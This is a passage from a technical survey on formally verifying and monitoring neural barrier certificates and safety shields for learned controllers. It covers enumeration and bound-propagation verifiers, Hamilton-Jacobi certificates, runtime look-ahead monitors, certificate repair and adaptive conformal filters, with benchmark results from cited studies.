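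The same method works for larger networks because few patterns occur on the boundary. A layer of 32 units has about 4.3 billion conceivable patterns. For one such network with two state variables, *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) reports only 20 that occur on the boundary, where B = 0. In discrete time, checking only the boundary is not enough, because a single step can carry the system from deep inside the region to the outside, so the verifier has to check every piece where B ≤ 0.

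A neural control barrier function needs an additional check where its linear pieces meet. Zhang and colleagues give the example B = |x| + |y| − 1, a four-unit network that defines a diamond-shaped region. The system is dx/dt = x + u and dy/dt = −x + 5y, where the controller may choose any force u. On each side of the diamond, a strong enough force in the correct direction stops B from rising. Near the top corner, this requires u to be about −5 or lower on the right side and about +5 or higher on the left. At the corner, y rises at a rate of 5 whatever u is, so the system leaves the diamond. A verifier that checked only inside the four pieces would have approved this function.

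Checking the meeting points separately can take a lot of computation, since n pieces that share a point form 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. Ren and colleagues prove that when the controller is fixed, it is enough to check each boundary piece together with its edges. Their condition is also necessary, so a violation shows that the region is not invariant. They applied it to 24 trained networks and found that seven were not valid barrier functions. The 2023 method confirmed only five of the 24, and on the others it was inconclusive or ran out of memory.

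### Enumeration, bounds and general solvers

The 2023 method first divides the state space into small boxes and discards those where B cannot be zero. It then uses linear programs to find which activation patterns occur on the boundary in the remaining boxes. Finally, it solves one optimisation problem for each piece of the boundary and each intersection of pieces, to check for a state where no permitted action keeps the system inside the boundary.

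To discard boxes quickly, it uses bound propagation, which computes limits on a network's output for a whole box of inputs. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, shows how this works. For x between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so simple interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 2. Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each unit depends on x:

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

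Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives a limit of 1, which is exact. In deeper networks the bounds are usually looser, so a verifier may fail to rule out a violation that does not exist. It then splits the box and tries again on each part. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with such splitting.

A satisfiability solver such as dReal or Z3 is more general. It takes a formula that describes a violation, for example "B = 0 and dB/dt > 0", and searches for a state that satisfies it. If none exists, the condition holds everywhere. dReal can handle sines and exponentials, but it allows a small numerical error, so a violation it reports may not be real, though its proofs that no violation exists are still reliable.

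On a two-variable benchmark with 20 units, dReal took 0.36 seconds and enumeration took 0.43. With 64 units, enumeration took two seconds, while dReal had not finished after three hours.

Enumeration slows down when there are many boundary pieces. For a spacecraft with six state variables and a network with three layers of 32 units, Zhang and colleagues had to check 207,405 activation patterns, which took 3.9 hours. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of pieces during training by adding a penalty when nearby states on the boundary have different activation patterns. For a smaller spacecraft network, this cut the number of pieces from 6,371 to 627, and the region still covered as much of the safe set. The SEEV verifier also runs quick sufficient tests before the exact ones. It checked a network for an eight-variable system in 22 seconds, whereas the 2023 method had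 not finished after three hours.

### A Hamilton-Jacobi certificate for a backup controller

Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, use a neural barrier function in a complete shield. They train the network to approximate a Hamilton-Jacobi value function, the function that reachability analysis uses to mark the largest safe region. Let h(s) be a function that is at most zero in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. The value function V(s) is the worst value of h that the system will ever reach from s if the best possible controller acts:

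V(s) = min over controllers of max over t ≥ 0 of h(sₜ).

For the braking car from the first section, h = −d. The best controller brakes fully and stops the car at a distance of d − v²/10 from the wall, so V = v²/10 − d. This is the same function as the car's B.

The standard way to compute V is on a grid, which with 100 values per variable and six variables would have a trillion points. A network avoids the grid, and it does not have to approximate V accurately. The safety proof needs only two conditions:

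- If V(s) ≤ 0, then h(s) ≤ 0.
- If V(s) ≤ 0, then V(s′) ≤ 0, where s′ is the next state under the backup controller.

These are the separation and no-exit conditions of a barrier certificate. They don't constrain the initial states, so an engineer has to check separately that the system starts where V ≤ 0.

The backup is a linear-quadratic regulator whose output u cannot go beyond ±c. Two ReLU units reproduce this limit exactly:

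ReLU(u + c) − ReLU(u − c) − c.

Clement and colleagues also use a ReLU network to approximate the system's motion under the backup, so the verifier only has to handle piecewise linear functions.

Their training method builds on Yang (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, which alternates between training, a search for violations and an attempt at a proof. The earlier search follows gradients from individual states towards nearby violations and can miss those elsewhere. An expensive verifier then has to find them. Clement and colleagues instead map the violations across the whole state space:

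1. They sample states, label each one according to whether it violates a condition, and train an ensemble of decision trees on the labels. The trees divide the state space into boxes and identify those likely to contain violations.
2. They draw states from these boxes, discard any that turn out to satisfy both conditions, and retrain V on the rest. If too few remain, they look for more near violations they already know.
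3. When several rounds in a row find no violation, they call the verifier. It either proves both conditions for the whole state space or returns a counterexample for further training.

The verifier uses mixed-integer linear programming, which represents whether each ReLU unit is on or off with a variable that is 1 or 0. It searches for a combination of states that violates a condition, using bounds to rule out many combinations at once. Only this step provides the proof, so mistakes by the decision trees can waste training time but cannot make an invalid certificate pass.

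The table compares this method with the gradient search. The backup stays safe for 100 simulated steps from some states, and coverage is the share of those states that V also marks as safe. Every network had two hidden layers of 32 units, and the figures are averages over three random starts.

| System | State variables | Coverage, gradient search | Coverage, new method | Total time, gradient search | Total time, new method |
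|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Model racing car | 4 | none found | 61.6% | over 9,000 s | 1,729 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

The new method was faster on every system. Most of its time went into training, since the final proof took 3 to 70 seconds. The gradient search's run times varied so much on the robot arm that at least one of its three runs must have taken more than five hours, even though the paper gives a limit of 150 minutes.

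Mapping the violations mattered most for the robot arm. Clement and colleagues obtained a verified certificate in about 2,100 training rounds with the map, but still had none after 5,000 when they replaced it with uniform random sampling. For the cart-pole, the map led to a certificate faster but did not increase coverage, because the violations have curved boundaries that boxes fit poorly. The cart-pole's certificate excludes more than half of the states from which the backup would have stayed safe, so a shield based on it would often intervene unnecessarily.

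At runtime, the shield works like the braking car's shield, with V in place of B. For four state variables, evaluating V once takes about 1,200 multiplications. The shield doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem, unlike the filters that solve a quadratic program at every step.

### The shield on a racing car

Clement and colleagues tested the model racing car's certificate in a physics simulator and on a real car at one-tenth scale. The four state variables are the car's sideways position, its heading error and the free space on its left and right. The controller under the shield was a conventional path follower, so the experiment did not involve a learned controller. Each of the five simulated runs had randomly placed obstacles, sensor errors and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds:

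| Controller | Runs with a collision | Share of steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower alone | 5 of 5 | – |
| Backup alone | 4 of 5 | – |
| Path follower with the shield | 0 of 5 | 58% |

The backup's collisions show that the simulation went beyond what the proof covers. If the car had started inside the region and followed the verified model, the backup would have kept it safe. In that model, the free space on each side is constant, but a track with obstacles narrows and widens.

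The certificate also does not fully explain the shield's success. The shielded car braked when the predicted state fell outside the region, and the proof does not cover this braking. Five runs is also a small sample. A system that crashed in 45 per cent of runs would still complete five in a row without a collision about one time in twenty.

The real car used the same certificate on an unfamiliar track and steered around six obstacles without a collision.

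### Certifying the learned controller itself

If a certificate covers the learned controller, the system needs no shield, because the controller alone keeps the system inside the region. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, certified a controller for a simulated spacecraft that must dock with another while obeying a speed limit that tightens as it approaches. The state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity.

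In simulated tests of this task, larger controller networks were not always safer. Over 4,000 runs each, controllers with two layers of 32 units stayed within the safety limits 5 per cent of the time, those with two layers of 64 always did, and those with two layers of 200 did so 92 per cent of the time.

Mandal and colleagues prove that the spacecraft stays safe and also that it eventually docks. Their certificate V has to satisfy three conditions, with constants α > β and ε > 0:

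- V ≤ β in every initial state.
- V ≥ α in every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the docking area where V ≤ β, V falls by at least ε in the next step.

V can never rise above β, so the spacecraft never reaches an unsafe state. Because V has a lower limit, it cannot keep falling forever, so the spacecraft must reach the docking area. The proof doesn't guarantee a quick arrival. In the experiments β was 1 and ε was 10⁻⁷, so if V could fall as low as −10, docking could take up to 110 million steps, though simulated controllers of similar size needed about 50.

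Mandal and colleagues train a controller with two layers of 20 units together with a certificate that has two layers of 30. Once the loss is zero, they use Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, to search for a counterexample. They add states near each counterexample to the training data and repeat. To make this easier, they fix the certificate's value, V, at −10 in the docking area and 1.2 in unsafe states instead of training the network to produce such values there, so the condition on unsafe states holds automatically.

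Without this filtering, only one of 25 attempts succeeded within 12 hours. With it, starting positions up to 3 metres from the target in each direction could be certified, but no attempt at 4 or 5 metres succeeded.

Composing certificates extends the guarantee to starting positions farther away. One controller takes the spacecraft from anywhere within 3 metres to the docking area. A second controller only has to bring it from within 5 metres to a state that the first certificate covers. A chain of five controllers covered starting positions up to 11 metres away. Building the chain took 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five attempts at each stage. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), a companion paper on the same task, reports that reachability analysis gave no formal guarantee.

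Zhao and colleagues trained controllers and barrier functions together in 2020, using one layer of five units for the controller and one layer of ten for the barrier. One of their examples shows a drawback of training a single network to be both safe and useful. A car had to follow a straight path and stay within 5 metres of it. The first verified controller kept the car within that limit but let it settle well away from the path. They had to add further terms to the loss to make the car follow the path closely.

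Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance*, start from a controller that already performs well. They enclose its output between polynomials and look for a barrier function with sum-of-squares methods. If the best candidate is not a valid barrier function, they use it as a penalty in the reward to guide further training of the controller. They report results for systems with up to 12 state variables.

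Retraining the learned controller voids its certificate, and the verifier has to analyse both the controller and the barrier function, so this approach suits small controllers best. A certificate for a backup controller avoids both problems, but the shield has to run at every step and sometimes interrupts the learned controller.

A barrier function can fail as a certificate for one controller and still work in a filter. Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-unit network for an aircraft that has to avoid a tree trunk. The solver dReal rejected the network as a certificate for the aircraft's usual steering law because, at one state with a margin of 0.0033, that law would have reduced the margin by 1.30 per second. With no steering, the margin would have grown. The network was still a valid control barrier function, so a filter could keep the usual steering law and correct it only near such states.

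### Size, speed and the accuracy of the model

The largest certificates in these studies cover only a few state variables. The table lists the verified network with the most state variables in each study, and the largest of these where there are several:

| Study | State variables | Hidden layers × units | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | 8 | 1 × 16 | 35 s |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | 8 | 4 × 16 | 22 s |
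| Ren and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 × 20 | 5.5 hours |
| Clement and colleagues, 2026 | 6 | 2 × 32 | 70 s for the final proof, 29 minutes with training |

The times show that difficulty depends on more than the number of state variables. The number of boundary pieces and the equations of motion also matter. Ren and colleagues verify the network for their six-variable nonlinear system against the system's actual equations. Clement and colleagues' robot arm has linear dynamics. For their nonlinear systems, such as the cart-pole, they verify V against a network that approximates the motion. This makes the analysis easier but leaves a gap in the proof.

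The safety theorem assumes that the approximation is exact throughout the region, which is unlikely for a network trained on samples of a nonlinear system. The method also trains a network to represent h, and an error in that network could leave an unsafe state inside the certified region.

Clement and colleagues suggest adding a margin to allow for errors in the predicted motion. If the predicted next state is wrong by at most 0.01 and V changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, the verifier can require V(s′) ≤ −0.05 instead of V(s′) ≤ 0, which ensures that the true next state has V ≤ 0. But the backup must then push the system inward from every point on the boundary, and some safe backups cannot do this. Full braking, for example, keeps the car's V constant, so it would fail with any margin, and the designer would have to choose a more cautious V.

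## Checking and repairing a barrier function during operation

If the verifier runs out of time, a machine may have to run with a barrier function that isn't fully verified. Even a complete proof can stop applying if the machine's surroundings change. In both cases, the barrier function's conditions may fail in the states the machine is about to enter.

Checking only those states takes far less work than checking all of them. A single path through the trillion-point grid from the previous section includes only about 100 points. Nobody knows the path in advance, but the states the machine could reach in the next few seconds often fill only a small region.

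### Verifying only the states just ahead

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) build a monitor on this idea in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. At each measurement, the monitor computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a fixed look-ahead time. It treats the learned controller as a black box and assumes only that its actions stay within known limits. A verifier then checks whether the barrier function's conditions hold inside the region.

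Suppose the braking car from the first section can also accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Starting at 13.8 m/s, it will travel between 11.3 and 15.3 m in one second, and between 19 and 55 m in three seconds. A longer look-ahead therefore takes more computation and includes more states that the car will never visit.

For barrier functions that are ReLU networks, each check has four steps:

1. The monitor extends the region one time step at a time. If the region still contains no unsafe state at the end of the look-ahead, the check stops there.
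2. If the region does contain an unsafe state, the monitor searches between the current state and that state for a point where B = 0.
3. It verifies the linear piece of the network at that point, which takes only a small set of linear inequalities.
4. It moves on to neighbouring pieces, whose activation patterns differ in one unit, until it has covered those that overlap the region.

If any piece fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe, such as a backup controller.

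Let h be the time the fail-safe needs to work and ε the interval between measurements. Henzinger and colleagues use a look-ahead of h + 2ε and require every check to finish within ε. One interval passes while the check runs and another before the next result arrives, which leaves h for the fail-safe. They prove that a positive result guarantees that the barrier conditions hold along the system's path for at least the next h seconds. At 13.8 m/s the car takes 2.76 s to stop, so with ten measurements a second it needs a look-ahead of 2.96 s.

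A much shorter look-ahead would be dangerous, because the first step skips the verifier when the car cannot reach an unsafe state within that time. With a look-ahead of one second, the verifier would first run about 15 m from the wall, but the car needs 19 m to stop. With 2.96 s, it would first run about 54 m from the wall.

It is less clear what the method verifies. The printed condition requires that B stay within the region under the controller's action, but a monitor without access to the controller cannot compute that action for states the system has not reached. If the monitor instead confirms that some permitted action satisfies the condition, a positive result shows that the fail-safe has a safe action available, but not that the learned controller will choose one.

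Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another in orbit, with six state variables and a new action every 0.1 s. Of the four barrier networks they used, the SEEV verifier verified the two smallest in 50 and 253 seconds and rejected the largest, which had 16 layers of 16 units, in 6 seconds. It had not finished checking the remaining network, which had eight layers, after two hours.

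The monitor raised no warnings in 323 runs for the two networks that had been proved valid. It found violations in the eight-layer network, which proved this certificate invalid. For the largest network, it raised warnings in 5 of the 323 runs with a 4-second look-ahead and in 181 with a 20-second look-ahead. Not all the extra warnings are useful, because a violation 20 seconds ahead may lie where the satellite never goes.

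The average check took less than 16 milliseconds, within the 100 milliseconds available. But the theorem requires every check to finish in time, and the average does not show how long the slowest check took. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks may take longer near the boundary of the safe region, where they cover more linear pieces. The machine also has the least time to react there.

### Retraining on observed violations

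The look-ahead check still needs a dynamics model. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) considers systems that engineers can run but whose equations they do not know. Its method monitors the system for violations and uses them to retrain the controller and the barrier function.

The first monitor flags a measured state if it is unsafe, if B is positive there, or if B is rising faster than the condition dB/dt ≤ −B allows. It estimates dB/dt from two successive measurements. The second monitor is meant to warn earlier. It treats the system as a point with limited acceleration and searches for the shortest time in which that point could reach a violation. The search uses gradient descent, so it can miss the fastest route and overestimate the time left.

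After a batch of runs, the method adds the flagged states to the training data and retrains both networks with penalties like those of Zhao and colleagues. If the controller already works well, the method can retrain the barrier function alone.

In the main test, a drone had to deliver a parcel while avoiding 1,024 other drones. Yu and colleagues collected data from 1,000 runs, retrained the networks and averaged the results over 50 further runs:

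| Source of new training data | Violations found | Time outside unsafe states | Time with B ≤ 0 | Time within the limit on dB/dt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Collisions only | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| First monitor | 548 | 99.13% | 100% | 90.66% |
| Second monitor, strict setting | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100% | 91.67% |
| Second monitor, lenient setting | 146 | 99.06% | 100% | 90.11% |

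The 146 violations found by the lenient monitor helped more than 878 collision states did, probably because the mistake that causes a collision happens earlier, so data from the collision itself do little to correct it.

The repaired drone still spent about 0.9 per cent of its time in unsafe states, roughly one second of a two-minute run. dB/dt also violated its limit at least 8 per cent of the time, so B was not a valid certificate. Yu and colleagues state that the method provides no guarantees about the repaired controller, which could be worse than the original, although they never saw this happen. Because the method learns from violations, including collisions, its data should come from a simulator or a protected test area.

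### Repairing the certificate around a new obstacle

A repair can restore a proof if the dynamics are known and only the surroundings have changed. Lv and colleagues add a stationary obstacle to a certified system and keep the old controller and barrier function outside a box around the obstacle. By default, the box extends past each side of the obstacle by twice the obstacle's width, so an obstacle between 2 and 3 m gets a box from 0 to 5 m.

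Inside the box, they look for a new barrier function B_new. It must meet the three conditions of a barrier certificate, with the states where the system can enter the box taking the place of the initial states. The method tries the cheapest kind of repair first:

1. It keeps the controller and reuses an existing barrier network, changing only the weights of the last layer. The network's output is linear in those weights, so a linear program can search for them.
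2. If no weights work, it also adjusts the controller by gradient descent to reduce the remaining violations, and solves the linear program again after each adjustment.
3. If that takes too long, it retrains the controller and the barrier network, but only inside the box.

The linear program checks a grid of states with margins large enough to cover the states in between, so a solution with no violations is already proved for every state inside the box.

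The method must then prove that the two barrier functions are compatible where the system enters and leaves. Just after entry, c·B_new must be at most λ times the lowest value that B can have just before entry, where c is a positive constant. A similar condition applies at exit.

These conditions are stricter than safety requires, so a safe repair can fail them. Suppose λ is 0.9 on both sides, B can be as low as −10 before entry, and the highest value of B_new on entry is −1. Then c must be at least 9. If B_new is also −1 just before the system leaves, B must be at most −8.1 just after. Safety alone requires only that B be at most zero, because the induction depends only on the sign.

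Lv and colleagues added obstacles one after another to four simulated systems:

| System | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, second obstacle | Repair, third obstacle | Full retraining, first obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 s | 14 s | 14 s | 1,516 s |
| B2 | 50 s | 54 s | 11 s | 1,310 s |
| Mountain car | 322 s | 29 s | 29 s | 1,114 s |
| Pendulum | 932 s | 83 s | 86 s | none in 7,200 s |

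Later repairs were usually faster because they could reuse the barrier network from the previous repair. Full retraining failed on every system from the second obstacle onwards, so the paper's average speed-up of 17.3 times is the mean of only three ratios, all for first obstacles.

The old certificate does not cover the new obstacle while the repair is running. A car at 13.8 m/s would travel 690 m during even the fastest of the first repairs, so the machine has to stop, stay away from the obstacle or rely on a shield. The repair is worthwhile if the obstacle remains. Over 200 runs of B1 with three obstacles, repair took 96 seconds in total, while the checks and interventions of Banerjee and colleagues' planning shield took 573 seconds.

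Once the repair succeeds, the proof again holds for unlimited time, provided the dynamics model and the obstacle's measured position are correct. Lv and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacle to allow for sensor errors. The proof covers only runs that enter the box after the repair, so a machine already inside needs another way to get out safely.

A controller can also be repaired without a barrier function. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) does this when a reachability check fails before deployment. Its controllers output one fixed action in each cell of a finite grid. If the predicted states include an unsafe one, the method looks for a different action in the step before. If no action helps, the mistake must have happened earlier, so the method goes back another step. It stores the corrected actions in a small table and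 leaves the controller unchanged in all other cells.

Kresse and colleagues prove that any repair the method returns is safe for the verified period, and that the search always ends, though it may not find a repair. In one test, a car's controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs but still failed verification. The method got it to pass in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells.

### Testing the certificate against observed motion

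Random disturbances make it harder to tell whether a certificate still holds, because B may occasionally rise even if its conditions are correct. The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) accumulates evidence over a whole run and needs no dynamics model.

The barrier function B used here is of a different kind from the one defined earlier. It is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. From any safe state, the expected value of B at the next step is no higher than its current value. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of B at the start. A run that starts at B = 0.03 therefore has at least a 97 per cent probability of staying safe.

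The monitor tests the condition on the expected value after every step and stops at the first alarm. An ordinary statistical test with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent has that rate only when it is used once, after a number of steps chosen in advance. Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If the monitor tested 20 independent batches of data at 5 per cent each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 per cent. If each test also reused the earlier data, the chance would grow more slowly, but it would still approach certainty over a long enough run.

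Cao and colleagues avoid this with a betting scheme. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1. At each step, it multiplies the stake by

1 + r(B(s′) − B(s)),

where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and r is the size of the bet, chosen before s′ is known. Keeping r between 0 and 1/B(s) ensures that the stake never becomes negative. If the certificate is valid, no bet has a positive expected gain, so the expected stake is at most 1 whenever the monitor stops. The probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is therefore at most one in 20. An alarm at 20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent per run, however often the monitor looks.

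The monitor bets more when B has been rising steadily and nothing when B has mostly been falling. If B falls from 0.4 to 0.04 and then climbs to 0.8, betting the maximum throughout only doubles the stake, because the stake rises and falls in proportion to B. Betting the maximum only during the climb multiplies the stake by 20 and raises the alarm.

The limit on r also restricts how early an alarm can come. During a steady climb, the stake cannot grow by a larger factor than B does. If B starts at 0.1, the stake cannot reach 20 until B reaches 2, but a state with B = 1 may already be unsafe.

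Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They introduced faults, such as rotating the arm's commands by 180 degrees or pushing its hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a fixed workspace. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm's joints were locked. To raise alarms earlier, they lowered the threshold at the start of each run, which increased the limit on false alarms from 10 to about 27 per cent.

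Of 180 runs with faults, 83 became unsafe without the monitor and 19 with it. With the ordinary threshold, 40 became unsafe. In one run, the alarm came 52 steps before the arm would have left the workspace. In some others, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence.

A monitor can raise an alarm even when the system stays safe. When Cao and colleagues added a disturbance to a simulated oscillator, the monitor raised an alarm in 47 per cent of runs because the disturbance had invalidated the certificate, but none of the runs became unsafe.

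### Adjusting a filter's margin to its errors

A filter can also use prediction errors to adjust how cautious it is, without raising an alarm. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) does this with a learned Hamilton-Jacobi value function. That function resembles the one Clement and colleagues verified, but it works from camera images, has not been verified, and assigns high values to safe states.

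Conformal prediction turns a predictor's past errors into a safety margin. If 80 per cent of past errors were below 0.3, a margin of 0.3 should have about an 80 per cent chance of covering the next error. This holds only if the order of the cases carries no information, which is not true of successive states of a moving machine.

Adaptive conformal inference therefore changes the margin after every step. An error larger than the margin counts as a miss, and the user chooses a target share of misses m. The method sets each margin so that a share mₜ of past errors exceed it, and updates that share by

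mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + ρ(m − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and ρ sets the speed of adjustment. With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.05, mₜ falls by 0.04 after a miss, which tends to widen the margin, and rises by 0.01 after any other step. The two changes balance when one step in five is a miss.

The filter subtracts the margin from the predicted safety value of the learned controller's action. If the result is too low, the filter switches to a second learned controller, which was trained for safety but also has not been proven safe.

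The method guarantees only the long-run share of misses. If mₜ starts at 0.2, the actual share after T steps is within 17/T of the target. That is less than 3 percentage points after 600 steps, but after 17 steps the bound allows any share. Misses can also cluster. After about 80 steps without a miss, mₜ passes 1 and the margin drops to zero. About 25 consecutive misses could then occur before the filter is certain to switch controllers.

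The filter also measures its errors against the learned value function at the next state, not against real collisions. If that function consistently treats a wall as open space, the filter records no error.

In a simulated driving task with 1,000 steps per run, the car spent an average of 140 steps in states the value function marked as unsafe when the filter used a fixed threshold, and 36 steps when it used the adaptive margin with m = 0.2. The car reached about 1.2 goals per run with either filter. Without a filter, it reached 5.9 goals but spent 287 steps in states marked as unsafe.

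### Whether a warning comes in time

A proof completed before deployment, or before the machine resumes after a repair, supports the strongest of these claims. A proof about the states just ahead covers only the next few seconds, and accumulated evidence can reveal a problem only after the system has behaved unexpectedly. The difference matters on the wet road from the first section, where the car brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5 and needs 23.8 m to stop instead of 19.

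The proof completed before deployment applies only while its assumptions hold, and it provides no way to detect when a wet road violates them. On a wet road, the shield first brakes about 19 m from the wall, which is too late to avoid a collision.

A monitor that verifies the states just ahead is wrong in the same way if its model also assumes 5 m/s². If the model instead allows for any full-braking deceleration from 4 to 5 m/s², the monitor detects that B can rise at the boundary even under full braking. With a look-ahead of 3.65 s, which allows for the longer stop, the warning comes more than 60 m from the wall, where the car can still stop easily.

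Accumulated evidence can be enough when a failure develops slowly and the machine can stop at any moment, as the robot arm can. For the car, the evidence comes too late however sensitive the test is, because the car's motion doesn't reveal the weak brakes until it brakes hard. By the time the shield makes it brake hard, a collision is certain. Shields with parametric safety proofs avoid this problem by initially assuming the weakest permitted brakes, so late evidence makes the car slower but not less safe.
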